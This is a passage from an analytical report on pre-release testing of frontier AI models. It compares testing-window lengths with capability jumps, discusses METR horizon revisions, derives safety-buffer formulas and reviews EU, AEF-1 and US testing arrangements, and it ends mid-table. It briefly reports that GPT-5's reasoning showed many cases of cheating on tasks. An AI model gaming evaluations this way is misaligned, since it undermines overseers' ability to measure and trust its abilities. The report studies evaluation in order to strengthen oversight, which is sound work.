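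Charnock and colleagues compare what evaluators can do in short and long testing windows, but they treat the length of the window as given. Checking whether larger capability jumps get shorter windows requires pairing miclchen's list of windows with Epoch AI's capability scores.

### Three OpenAI models, and GPT-4

METR tested o1-preview, o3 and GPT-5 before OpenAI released them, so the evaluator and the developer stay the same across these models.

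| Model | Earlier model | ECI gain | METR's working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | GPT-4o | 135.9 − 128.8 = 7.1 | 6 days |
| o3 | o1 | 147.1 − 142.7 = 4.4 | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | o3 | 150.0 − 147.1 = 2.9 | 21 days |

The largest jump got the shortest test and the smallest jump got the longest. A rank correlation expresses this as a number by comparing the order of the models on two lists. It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other:

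ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. o1-preview ranks first for its jump and third for its window, a difference of −2. o3 ranks second on both lists, and GPT-5 ranks third and first, a difference of 2. The squares add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/24 = −1, exactly as the claim predicts.

But three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a perfect reversal would occur by chance one time in six. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for o3 runs from 144.4 to 153.0, so o3 may not have been a larger jump than GPT-5. If those two jumps swapped ranks, the correlation would be −0.5.

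GPT-4 is a counterexample, with a large jump and about six months of testing. The exact size of its jump is uncertain because Epoch AI has no score for text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 released a few months before GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 Turbo versions that Epoch does score were all released after GPT-4 and range from 112.6 to 118.0. GPT-4 scored 125.8, which puts its gain between 7.8 and 13.2 points. Even the low figure is larger than o1-preview's gain, though by less than a point. GPT-4 therefore ranks first for both jump and testing time, and adding it changes the correlation from −1 to 0.2.

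This comparison is unfair to the claim, because the six months cover OpenAI's whole testing campaign. The correlation depends heavily on how long a typical tester had, which is unknown:

| Typical tester's time with GPT-4 | Rank correlation across the four models |
|---|---|
| Under 6 days | −1 |
| 6 to 15 days | −0.8 |
| 15 to 21 days | −0.4 |
| Over 21 days | 0.2 |

Recruiting began seven months before release, so many experts probably had access for more than 21 days, though some may have spent only a few afternoons testing.

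GPT-4o is a fairer comparison for GPT-4, because OpenAI described its testing as a campaign too. GPT-4o gained only 1.2 points over the latest GPT-4 Turbo and had about two and a half months of testing before release. GPT-4 had both the larger jump and the longer campaign, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

### Eleven models and a second baseline

The table below adds the other models with both an ECI score and a usable window, leaving out whole campaigns. The window is the longest that any single outside evaluator is known to have had. The last column compares each model with the best one any company had already released, so it is negative for models behind the frontier. The one-week window for Claude Sonnet 4 comes from Charnock and colleagues.

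| Model | Longest window | Developer's earlier model | Gain over it | Gain over the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 6 days | GPT-4o | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| o1-mini | 12 days | GPT-4o | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 7 days | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 7 days | GPT-4o | 8.8 | −5.1 |
| o3 | 15 days | o1 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 days | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.5 | −4.8 |
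| GPT-5 | 21 days | o3 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 7 days | Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.5 | −3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8 | −3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 days | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 days | GPT-5.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

METR tested six of these models: the two o1 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5. UK AISI tested Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. With Sonnet 4.5's window counted as six days, the rank correlations between jump and window are:

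| Models compared | Jump over the developer's earlier model | Jump over the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, o3 and GPT-5 | −1 | −1 |
| The same three and GPT-4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| METR's six | −0.55 | 0.06 |
| All eleven | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| UK AISI's three | −0.5 | −1 |

A negative correlation between the size of a capability jump and the length of the testing window would support the claim that the largest jumps get the least testing. METR's six models support it moderately when jumps are measured against the developer's own earlier model, although chance would produce a correlation at least that negative roughly one time in seven. That support disappears when jumps are measured against the frontier. Across all eleven models, there is no relationship when the baseline is the developer's earlier model, and larger jumps tend to get slightly longer windows when the baseline is the frontier.

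GPT-4.5 accounts for much of the difference between the two baselines. It was a large advance over GPT-4o, but OpenAI had already released o1, a reasoning model that scored 5.1 points higher than GPT-4.5. Counting GPT-4.5 as a step backwards from o1 is enough to weaken the correlation for METR's six models from −0.55 to −0.20. The frontier is the better baseline for judging new dangers, though the jump from GPT-4o better indicates how much of METR's experience with the series still applied.

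The three Claude models that UK AISI tested fit the claim better. It spent three working days on Opus 4.6, the largest jump of the three by either baseline, and eight days on Opus 4.5. But the American centre, CAISI, had a week with each of those two models, although Opus 4.6 gained about twice as much over its predecessor as Opus 4.5 did. Outside evaluators also had a week with Claude Sonnet 4, which gained only half a point. Anthropic may have offered most evaluators about a week, whatever the model.

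The table omits some relevant cases. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a two-week window but has no ECI score. Google's outside testers had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks", which is too vague to rank. It scored about 10 points above Gemini 1.0 Pro, and a jump that large with a fairly long window would count against the claim. The most important omission is GPT-6 Astra, which is missing because Epoch AI's table of scores ends in June 2026. Astra was a large advance in hacking, and Apollo had it for three days. Adding it would probably support the claim, at least if its overall gain was also large.

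### Later revisions of time horizons

The length of a testing window shows how much time evaluators had, but later estimates of the same model's abilities are a closer proxy for what they missed. If short testing leaves abilities hidden, later estimates should be higher than the original ones, and they should rise most for the models that made the largest jumps.

METR (2026) published new horizon estimates for 14 models in January 2026. The change in doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new horizon to the old one, so a rise from 138 to 214 minutes is log₂(214/138) = 0.63 doublings.

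| Model | First estimate | January 2026 estimate | Change in doublings | ECI gain over earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −0.63 | 7.8 to 13.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 0.10 | 7.5 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 0.36 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 0.63 | 2.9 |
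| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 0.15 | 2.8 |

The largest jumps did not get the largest upward revisions. The rank correlation between jump size and revision is −0.54 for the six models and −0.2 without GPT-4, but we would expect a positive correlation if the claim were true. Testing time doesn't explain the revisions either, since GPT-5 had both the largest upward revision and METR's longest known testing window.

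That is weak evidence against the claim, because the revisions mostly don't measure how far the earlier elicitation fell short. METR had changed the test by adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31. A model that does unusually well on the new tasks gets a higher horizon even if METR elicits it no better than before.

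METR had also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, which UK AISI developed. METR ran the old tasks in both for five models, so some of the revisions can be split into the effect of the software and the effect of the new tasks. o3's horizon on the old tasks fell from 94 minutes in Vivaria to 78 in Inspect, a loss of 0.27 doublings. The new tasks then raised it to 121 minutes, a gain of 0.63, so all of o3's net upward revision of 0.36 doublings came from the tasks. Opus 4.5 lost 0.10 doublings from the change of software and gained 0.25 from the tasks. GPT-5 was not among the five models, so its revision can't be split this way.

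Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the old tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes when METR changed the software. The model and the tasks were the same, so the older software may have failed to draw out some of the model's ability. The rise could also be noise, since the interval for the second estimate runs from 71 to 437 minutes. When METR compared scores task by task, it found a statistically significant difference only for GPT-4o and o3, and both had done better in the older software. METR took this as reasonable evidence that those two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold.

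METR also changed its statistical method. The original method included a penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow, which inflated the horizons of strong models. METR (2026) removed the penalty in March, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or 0.32 doublings. Earlier models' horizons changed less. A 20% correction is nearly as large as o3's whole revision, and it came from reanalysing existing results. Readers can't simply subtract this correction from the changes in the table, because the penalty affected the first estimates too.

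METR's analysis also shows that a model's estimated horizon can change substantially without any new elicitation. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR replaced its results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowered the same model's horizon from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its estimates.

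For these reasons, the revisions are weak evidence either way. They do rule out a simple argument for the claim, that GPT-5's rise from 138 to 214 minutes shows METR had missed a third of the model's ability.

### When a newer checkpoint does better

Growth in capability and a shortfall in elicitation are also easy to confuse when evaluators test a model twice. Suppose an institute gives a model ten attempts at a simulated network attack, and the model succeeds three times. A few weeks later, a newer checkpoint succeeds six times out of ten.

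Further training may have improved the model. But the institute may also have improved its scaffold or raised the token budget between the tests, and the older checkpoint might also have succeeded six times with those changes. The difference could also be due to chance. If both checkpoints were equally capable and the nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, the newer checkpoint would come out at least this far ahead about 18% of the time.

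The institute could separate these explanations by keeping the older checkpoint and running both versions in both set-ups, with enough attempts to reduce the noise. Suppose it makes 100 attempts in each case:

| | Original set-up | Improved set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Older checkpoint | 30 successes | 50 successes |
| Newer checkpoint | 40 successes | 60 successes |

In this invented result, the better set-up adds 20 successes and the extra training adds 10. A reader who compared only the first and last tests would see a gain of 30 and could attribute all of it to either cause. The 20 successes count toward the shortfall if the institute could have built the better set-up the first time. The other 10 also count toward it if the newer checkpoint is the version the developer released, but they count as growth if the developer trained that checkpoint after release.

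### Other explanations for the pattern

Release dates could explain the perfect correlation between larger jumps and shorter testing for o1-preview, o3 and GPT-5. OpenAI released the models in September 2024, April 2025 and August 2025. Over that period, its jumps happened to get smaller while METR's working time got longer, possibly because METR and OpenAI became better at arranging evaluations.

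Statisticians often remove the effect of a third variable with a partial correlation. With J for jump, W for window and D for release date, it is

r(JW·D) = (r(JW) − r(JD) × r(WD)) / √((1 − r(JD)²)(1 − r(WD)²)).

For these three models, r(JW) and r(JD) are both −1 and r(WD) is 1. The numerator is −1 − (−1 × 1) = 0 and the denominator is also 0, so the formula is undefined. Once the dates are known, these three models give no further information about whether jump size affects the window.

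Differences in testing between years could also distort comparisons that include newer models. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said in July that they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Their complaint is consistent with the short windows of 2026, but the models are unnamed, so it doesn't show whether the largest advances lost the most testing time. Axios also reported that security benchmarks were becoming too expensive to build as larger tests used more computing power. If so, a day of testing in 2026 may yield less elicitation than a day in 2024 did.

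Pooling evaluators creates a different problem, because all three testing windows longer than eight days in the table of eleven models come from METR's work on OpenAI models. Looking at one evaluator at a time avoids this, but leaves only three to six models to compare.

Missing figures could hide a real relationship or create a false one. If there were four models, one for each combination of large or small capability jump and long or short testing window, jump size and window length would be unrelated. But if the developer of the model with a large jump and a short window kept the window secret out of embarrassment, the only short window left in the published data would belong to a model with a small jump. The data would then suggest that large jumps get more testing.

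The horizon data are also incomplete. METR warns readers not to treat its published horizons as a full record of the most capable models, and it publishes only estimates it is confident in. Its list of recent models without a published horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR often leaves out a model because of limited capacity, but a horizon is also harder to estimate confidently when the tasks are too easy for the model. The largest shortfalls may therefore be among the most likely to be missing from the data.

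Finally, evaluators with longer windows may also have had deeper access. For instance, METR's automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. If METR measured GPT-5 more accurately than o1-preview, the extra days and the better access could each be responsible, so counting only days could overstate how much the extra time helped.

### A test that would settle the question

The most useful new data would come from retesting the same checkpoint months after release, with conditions held as constant as possible. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that frontier safety frameworks mostly call for a new assessment after training events, such as a finished training run or a jump in computing power. A better scaffold for an old model usually doesn't trigger one, so retests of older models may be rare.

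Individual comparisons show that the gap can be large. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved around 33% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use that model. Because the model and benchmark were the same, the difference of about 29 points is much closer to an elicitation shortfall than METR's revisions are. But the best scaffolds often use more computing power and have prompts written for that benchmark. They also differ from model to model, so a gap of 29 points for one model and 10 for the next might only mean that better engineers built scaffolds for the first.

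*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) avoids that problem by running five models in the same three scaffolds, with the tasks and conditions fixed. A study of capability jumps could use the same design, but it would need pairs of successive models from the same developer, some with small jumps between them and some with large ones. It would also need records of the original pre-release evaluations.

For each model, a team would first repeat the original evaluation on a fresh set of tasks, with the same checkpoint, scaffold, token budget and number of attempts. This would give M, the measured capability. The team would then spend perhaps three months improving the elicitation on separate practice tasks before running the model on the fresh tasks again. The second score would estimate C, the capability under thorough elicitation, and the difference between the scores would be the shortfall. Because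 both scores would come from the same tasks, a change in the task suite, such as METR's expansion, could not distort the result.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* proposes organising the improvements for coding agents as a ladder of scaffolds. The first rung has no tools, and later rungs let the agent run tests, search for code, and finally write its own tools and keep them. Every model would attempt the same tasks on every rung and keep revising after its first success. If stronger models gained more from the upper rungs, the results would also show which kind of help a short evaluation is most likely to miss.

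The team would have to vary the token budget separately, or it could mistake the effect of a larger budget for that of a better scaffold. It would also have to separate new methods from old ones. It could spend the first half of its time using only techniques that were public before the model's release, then record a score before trying newer ones. Only that first score would count towards the shortfall.

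The team could get separate estimates of C by splitting the fresh tasks at random, using one half to calculate the jump and the other to calculate the shortfall. A lucky result on one half would then affect only one of the two numbers.

This design would show whether larger jumps left larger shortfalls, but not how much of the difference came from shorter testing windows. To measure that, a developer could give the same new model to two equally experienced teams, choosing at random which team gets five days and which gets 20. Repeating this over many releases would show how much the extra days help and whether they help more when the jump is large.

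No single evaluator has published testing windows for enough models to answer this question convincingly. By a standard approximation, a study needs about 29 releases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the 5% significance level, or about ten for a correlation of 0.8. One developer could take years to release 29 suitable models, so several developers would have to take part.

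Developers would also have to keep old checkpoints available. METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. It had to test o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with its old software, before OpenAI withdrew them. Including o1-preview in such a study would be especially valuable because it combined a large capability jump with a six-day testing window.

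## What a correlation between growth and shortfall does to a safety buffer

A developer has to set its safety buffer without knowing how much its tests missed or how much the model will improve before the next assessment. Suppose the danger threshold is a time horizon of 100 hours. With a buffer of one doubling, the developer treats the model as dangerous once its measured horizon reaches 50 hours, and with two doublings, once it reaches 25 hours. If large shortfalls tend to come with fast growth, a buffer calculated as though the two were unrelated will be too small.

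S is still the elicitation shortfall, but from here on G is the capability growth between this assessment and the next, and J is the jump at release.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks a buffer to cover

AI developers can use the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety buffer, which the Code calls a "safety margin".

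The Code lists both quantities among the things this margin must account for. Its example of a change in the sources of risk is "capability improvements after the time of assessment", which is G. Its examples of weaknesses in the assessment are "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments", and under-elicitation is S. The margin must also allow for safeguards failing, for instance because somebody gets around them.

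The passage sets no size for the margin and does not mention that its parts may be related. A developer could add two separate allowances, calculate one joint allowance, or combine the two as if they were independent, and all three would fit the wording. But developers have to give the EU's AI Office details of their margins before release, so the office could ask which method they used.

A developer's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* treats growth and shortfall more separately. The developer sets "alert thresholds" to warn it that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next risk assessment. It may lower these thresholds or test more often if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is no longer adequate. Elsewhere, the framework calls for conservatism because other people may put more effort into elicitation than the developer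 did. If growth and shortfall are positively correlated, faster progress is also a reason to be more conservative about elicitation.

### The buffer formula

A buffer that covers both quantities is

buffer = mean S + mean G + k√(var S + var G + 2ρ × sd S × sd G).

The means are the average shortfall and the average growth. The standard deviation (sd) measures how widely a quantity varies around its mean, and the variance (var) is the standard deviation squared. ρ is the correlation between S and G, and k sets the level of caution. If S and G together follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, k = 1.645 leaves a 5% chance that their sum exceeds the buffer.

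The last term under the square root accounts for the correlation. When S and G are independent, a large shortfall often coincides with ordinary growth, so the sum varies less than it would if the two tended to be high together. This partial cancelling is rarer when the correlation is positive and more common when it is negative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that S has a mean of 0.5 doublings and an sd of 0.4, and G has a mean of 1.5 and an sd of 0.6. A time horizon that doubles every four months would grow by 1.5 doublings in six months, the longest gap the Code normally allows between updated reports on a developer's most capable models. If S and G are uncorrelated, the buffer is 2 + 1.645 × √(0.16 + 0.36) = 3.19 doublings.

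| Correlation | Buffer needed, in doublings | Measured horizon at which to act, for a 100-hour threshold | Chance of exceeding a 3.19 buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.87 | 13.7 hours | 1.2% |
| 0 | 3.19 | 11.0 hours | 5% |
| 0.5 | 3.43 | 9.3 hours | 8.7% |
| 1 | 3.65 | 8.0 hours | 11.8% |

If the developer assumes that growth and shortfall are independent but their correlation is really 0.5, its buffer fails 8.7% of the time instead of 5%. Getting back to 5% requires adding a quarter of a doubling to the buffer, or about one month of progress at this pace. This looks like a fairly modest precaution, given that public data on testing windows and later re-measurements don't even show whether the correlation is positive or negative. It still has a commercial cost, since most leads over rivals are short.

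Leaving out the shortfall would be a larger mistake. A 95% allowance for growth alone is 1.5 + 1.645 × 0.6 = 2.49 doublings, and the sum of S and G would exceed it 25% of the time even if they were independent.

The correlation matters more when the developer tolerates less risk. For a failure chance of one in a thousand, k is about 3.1 and the buffer that assumes independence is 4.2 doublings. With that buffer and a correlation of 0.5, the failure chance is about 0.5%, five times what the developer intended. If the developer intended a 5% failure chance, the same correlation would less than double it.

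### Separate allowances and joint ones

An evaluation team might set the allowance for the shortfall while a forecasting team sets the one for growth. If each team wants a 95% allowance, the evaluation team gets 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.4 = 1.16 doublings and the forecasting team gets 2.49. The two add up to 3.65, the same as the joint buffer at a correlation of 1.

The results match because, when ρ = 1, the expression under the square root becomes (sd S + sd G)², and its root is the sum of the two standard deviations. Simple addition therefore already covers full linear correlation in this example, and it gives a larger buffer than necessary if the true correlation is lower.

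The error comes from combining the allowances as if they were independent. They are 0.66 and 0.99 doublings above their means, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 1.19, which leads back to the buffer of 3.19. Analysts normally combine independent measurement errors this way, so even a careful one could easily do it here out of habit. A simulation that draws S and G from separate distributions makes the same assumption, but it is harder to notice there because no correlation appears in the calculation.

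Simple addition is a reasonable default while the correlation is unknown. It makes the buffer at most 0.46 doublings larger than assuming independence would, or a little under two months at this pace, and it doesn't require an estimate of ρ. It still depends on good estimates of the means and standard deviations.

### What fast growth implies about the shortfall

A correlation also lets a developer revise its estimate of the shortfall once it can see how fast capability is growing. If growth turns out to be g, the expected shortfall is

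mean S + ρ × (sd S / sd G) × (g − mean G).

At a correlation of 0.5, growth of 2.7 doublings raises the expected shortfall from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 / 0.6) × 1.2 = 0.9. The expected total is then 3.6 doublings, which exceeds the 3.43 buffer that was adequate on average. The evaluation team's separate allowance of 1.16 fails for 5% of all releases, but for about 23% of those followed by 2.7 doublings of growth.

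Nobody knows g at the time of the assessment, but the developer can track it afterwards. If capability is rising unusually fast three months after release, the developer has reason to bring the next assessment forward and to retest the released model with more effort to elicit its abilities, since the original test probably missed more than usual.

This reasoning must also assume that a large jump at release, J, predicts fast growth afterwards. The concern about short testing is that S is larger when J is larger, but the buffer depends on G, the growth after the assessment. Without this assumption, a link between S and J does not make S and G correlated.

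That is plausible when the jump comes from a new training method that developers have only begun to exploit. By Epoch AI's scores, o1 gained another 6.8 points over o1-preview, which had come out about three months earlier. But GPT-4 was also a large jump, and no model overtook it for almost a year. A large jump may use up the easiest improvements, which would slow later growth.

If S and G are related only through the jump J, their correlation ρ is the product of their correlations with J. If both of those are 0.5, ρ is 0.25. The required buffer is then 3.32 doublings, and a buffer set by assuming independence fails 6.9% of the time. Two moderate correlations with the jump therefore have only a small effect on a buffer that is the same for every release.

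The effect is much larger for a single release whose jump is known. On the same assumptions, the developer needs a buffer of 3.03 doublings after an average jump. After a jump two standard deviations above average, the expected shortfall is 0.9 and the expected growth is 2.1, so the buffer must be 4.03. After such a jump, the fixed buffer of 3.32 would fail about 31% of the time. This favours setting the buffer separately for each release. As with tiered testing, the developer should start from a high estimate of the jump.

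### When both are extreme at once

A single correlation can hide how often extreme values coincide. Suppose one release in ten uses a new training method, which raises the average shortfall (S) by 0.8 doublings and average growth (G) by 1.2. Suppose also that S and G vary independently among releases that use the method, and among those that don't. If ordinary releases have a mean S of 0.42 and a mean G of 1.38, and the standard deviations within each group are 0.32 for S and 0.48 for G, then the overall means and standard deviations are the same as before and the correlation is 0.36.

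For that correlation, the formula gives a buffer of 3.37 doublings, which is meant to fail 5% of the time but fails 8% of the time. Nearly all the failures involve the new method. The buffer is too small in 77% of releases that use it and in only 0.3% of ordinary ones. Simple addition gives a buffer of 3.65 doublings, which would fail 6.1% of the time, still above the 5% target. A developer that knew it was releasing a new kind of model could use the averages for that group, which would give a buffer of 4.75 doublings.

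Structural engineers face a similar problem when loads on a building rise together, as in heavy snow. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues) describes two ways of handling uncertainty under Europe's building standards. Partial factors resemble separate allowances, while fuller probabilistic methods can model the uncertainties jointly. The fuller methods still have to model the right kind of dependence, as *A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies* (Torre, Marelli and colleagues, 2017) showed with a simulated 24-metre truss carrying six loads. The truss failed 1.5 times in 100,000 when the loads were independent and 3.4 times when they were weakly correlated in the usual Gaussian way, which gives joint extremes almost no weight. When the rank correlations were the same but extreme loads tended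 to coincide, it failed about 50 times in 100,000. In a simulated dome, however, stronger dependence between the loads made failure much rarer, because uneven loading was the greater danger. Shortfall and growth are more like the loads on the truss, since both bring the model closer to the threshold.

AI developers are less able than engineers to estimate this kind of dependence. Torre and colleagues estimated it fairly well from 300 simulated sets of loads, although the resulting failure probability was about 35% too low. No developer has anything like 300 comparable releases, so developers would have to rely partly on judgement about which releases could combine a large shortfall with fast growth. New kinds of model are the obvious candidates.

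### Counting the same ability twice

The formula also assumes that S and G don't overlap. Suppose evaluators measure a horizon of 8 hours, and two months after release an outside team gets 16 hours from the same model with a scaffold that the evaluators could have built. The evaluation team records this as one doubling of shortfall, and the forecasting team, which tracks the best result from the developer's models, records it as one doubling of growth. The next buffer will then allow for two doublings, although the best result rose by only one.

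The Code allows this confusion. Its examples of later changes in a model's capabilities include "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". Evaluators can try both before release, so a gain from either may be part of the original shortfall.

Double counting can also create a false correlation. Suppose the records behind the 0.5 and 1.5 averages share a component with a mean of 0.3 doublings and an sd of 0.3, and S and G are otherwise unrelated. Their apparent correlation will be 0.3² / (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.375, and the formula will give a buffer of 3.38 doublings. Counting the shared component only once gives 2.78. With the larger buffer, the developer would restrict models more than two months earlier than necessary, and might also wrongly conclude that its tests fail most when progress is fastest.

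The opposite mistake is to count a gain in neither allowance. This happens to the gain from the outside team's scaffold if the evaluators treat everything found after release as growth while the forecasters count only gains from further training. The two teams can avoid both mistakes by recording the scaffold, token budget and model version behind every score. *Frontier Lag* describes a similar practice at the UK's AI Security Institute, which follows results across models and elicitation methods and treats any one benchmark score as a snapshot.

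A developer could also estimate the total directly, without dividing it into S and G. For each past release, it would subtract the pre-release test result from the best result anyone had obtained from that model or its updates by the next assessment. A buffer based on these differences would reflect any correlation between S and G, including extremes that coincide, and would count each ability once.

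Among 20 past releases, a developer would expect only one to exceed a 95% buffer, so the estimate would depend heavily on one or two cases. A test that ran out of hard tasks would also understate the rise. And because the total combines shortfall and growth, the developer couldn't tell whether to use its next month for longer testing or for more frequent assessments.

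## Rules and access arrangements that change how testing time is set

Developers still mostly decide how long outside evaluators get with a new model. A European code and a standard written by evaluators both treat about four weeks as a reasonable period, and the American government can get access to a model up to 30 days before release if the developer agrees. Newer arrangements give evaluators deeper access or let them start while the model is still in training. If elicitation falls further short when the capability jump is larger, a good arrangement would give models with larger jumps more testing time, but most existing arrangements don't.

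### Twenty business days in the European Code

Developers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) promise their evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. It also says outside evaluators should get adequate time on the same terms as in-house teams.

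The 20 days are not a strict minimum, because the right amount of time depends on the risk and on how new the evaluation method is. The size of the capability jump isn't a separate factor, but a large jump could still justify more time if evaluators had to develop new methods, as METR did when its basic scaffold didn't suit o1-preview.

The size of the capability jump matters more for whether outsiders test the model at all than for how long they get. A developer can skip external evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, such as one whose risks it has already assessed and accepted. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. So outside evaluators might get no time with a model that barely improves on the reference model, but 20 days with one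 that clearly improves on it, whether by 5 points or 15.

Quick benchmarks can miss part of a capability jump, which is also the weakness of tiered testing. The Code partly deals with this by requiring a wide safety margin for measurement error. Suppose the reference model scored 60% and the new one 58%, but the quick test may have missed 5 points of the new model's ability. Its real score could be 63%, so the developer shouldn't use the exemption.

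A developer can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it looks for them early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none who are qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Developers could plausibly need this exception when several launch models in the same fortnight.

Outside evaluators have usually had much less than 20 days. The figures below come from miclchen, and from NPR for Astra. All five models came out after the Commission published the Code.

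| Model | Evaluator | Weekdays of testing | Share of 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | 4 | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 6 | 30% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | About 10 | 50% |
| GPT-5 | METR | About 15 | 75% |

METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint exactly 20 weekdays before the model's release, which would match the Code's example if METR kept its access throughout.

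Signing the Code is voluntary, but European regulators will presume that developers who follow it comply with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. OpenAI released Astra a month after that date. A developer that relied on the Code for such a release could argue that four days were enough for a narrow set of ready-made tests. The wording allows that argument, so the 20-day figure will matter only if officials insist on it.

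They will also need enough staff to check. The chairs who led drafting of this part of the Code called for about 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit, in a statement that appears with the Code's main text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The main text also provides for testing without a launch deadline. During development, signatories run lighter evaluations at chosen points, such as after a certain amount of training computation. After release, they give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators could use this access to improve elicitation and find out how much the pre-release tests missed, although the public would already have the model.

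### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, wrote AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to a sentence miclchen quotes from it, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems". AEF-1 therefore ties testing time more closely to the model than the Code does. But novelty isn't the same as a large jump in capability, and a developer might call a model an ordinary successor while the evaluator considers it novel.

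The standard doesn't bind the developers who control access. SecureBio, which helped write it, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra, reduced the scope of its assessment, and then got only four days, NPR reported. SecureBio disclosed this along with the 20-day figure. In its published principles, it also promises to say when its access was insufficient and how that probably affected its judgement of the risk. Readers can then give the results less weight, but disclosure doesn't give evaluators more time to test.

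Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that insists on 20 working days may therefore get no access. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Even an evaluator that got 14 days' notice and started immediately would have only ten working days, half the time it needed.

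Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. That would strengthen evaluators' bargaining position, but they would also need more people. A team that now spends one week on each of 12 models a year would need 48 weeks to spend four weeks on each. If the law came into force before evaluators could hire, they would have to test fewer models or assign fewer people to each one.

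### Up to 30 days for the American government

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days contain about 21 weekdays, so the longest American window nearly matches the European example. But 30 days is the maximum and participation is voluntary, so a developer can offer three days or none. Trump had called off signing an earlier version because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

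The testing framework that Stanciuc reported on in August covers hacking, so a model with a large jump in hacking ability could get government testing that a model with an equally large jump in biology would not. The White House hadn't published the framework when CBS News reported on it in September, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a more capable model gets a longer test. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did disclose that the company had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive".

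Altman may also accept a stricter system. *AI #179 Part 2*, by thezvi, quotes a reporter's notes in which Altman is open to mandatory testing before release but adds that the "right version matters a lot". The version matters for testing time because a law that required a test without setting its length would guarantee evaluators access but could leave them with the same few days.

At the end of September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document in which they pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR described it as a signal that there would be no government regulation for now. The steps are voluntary, so developers still control how long testing lasts.

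### Deeper access for larger jumps

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels and suggest when each might be suitable:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
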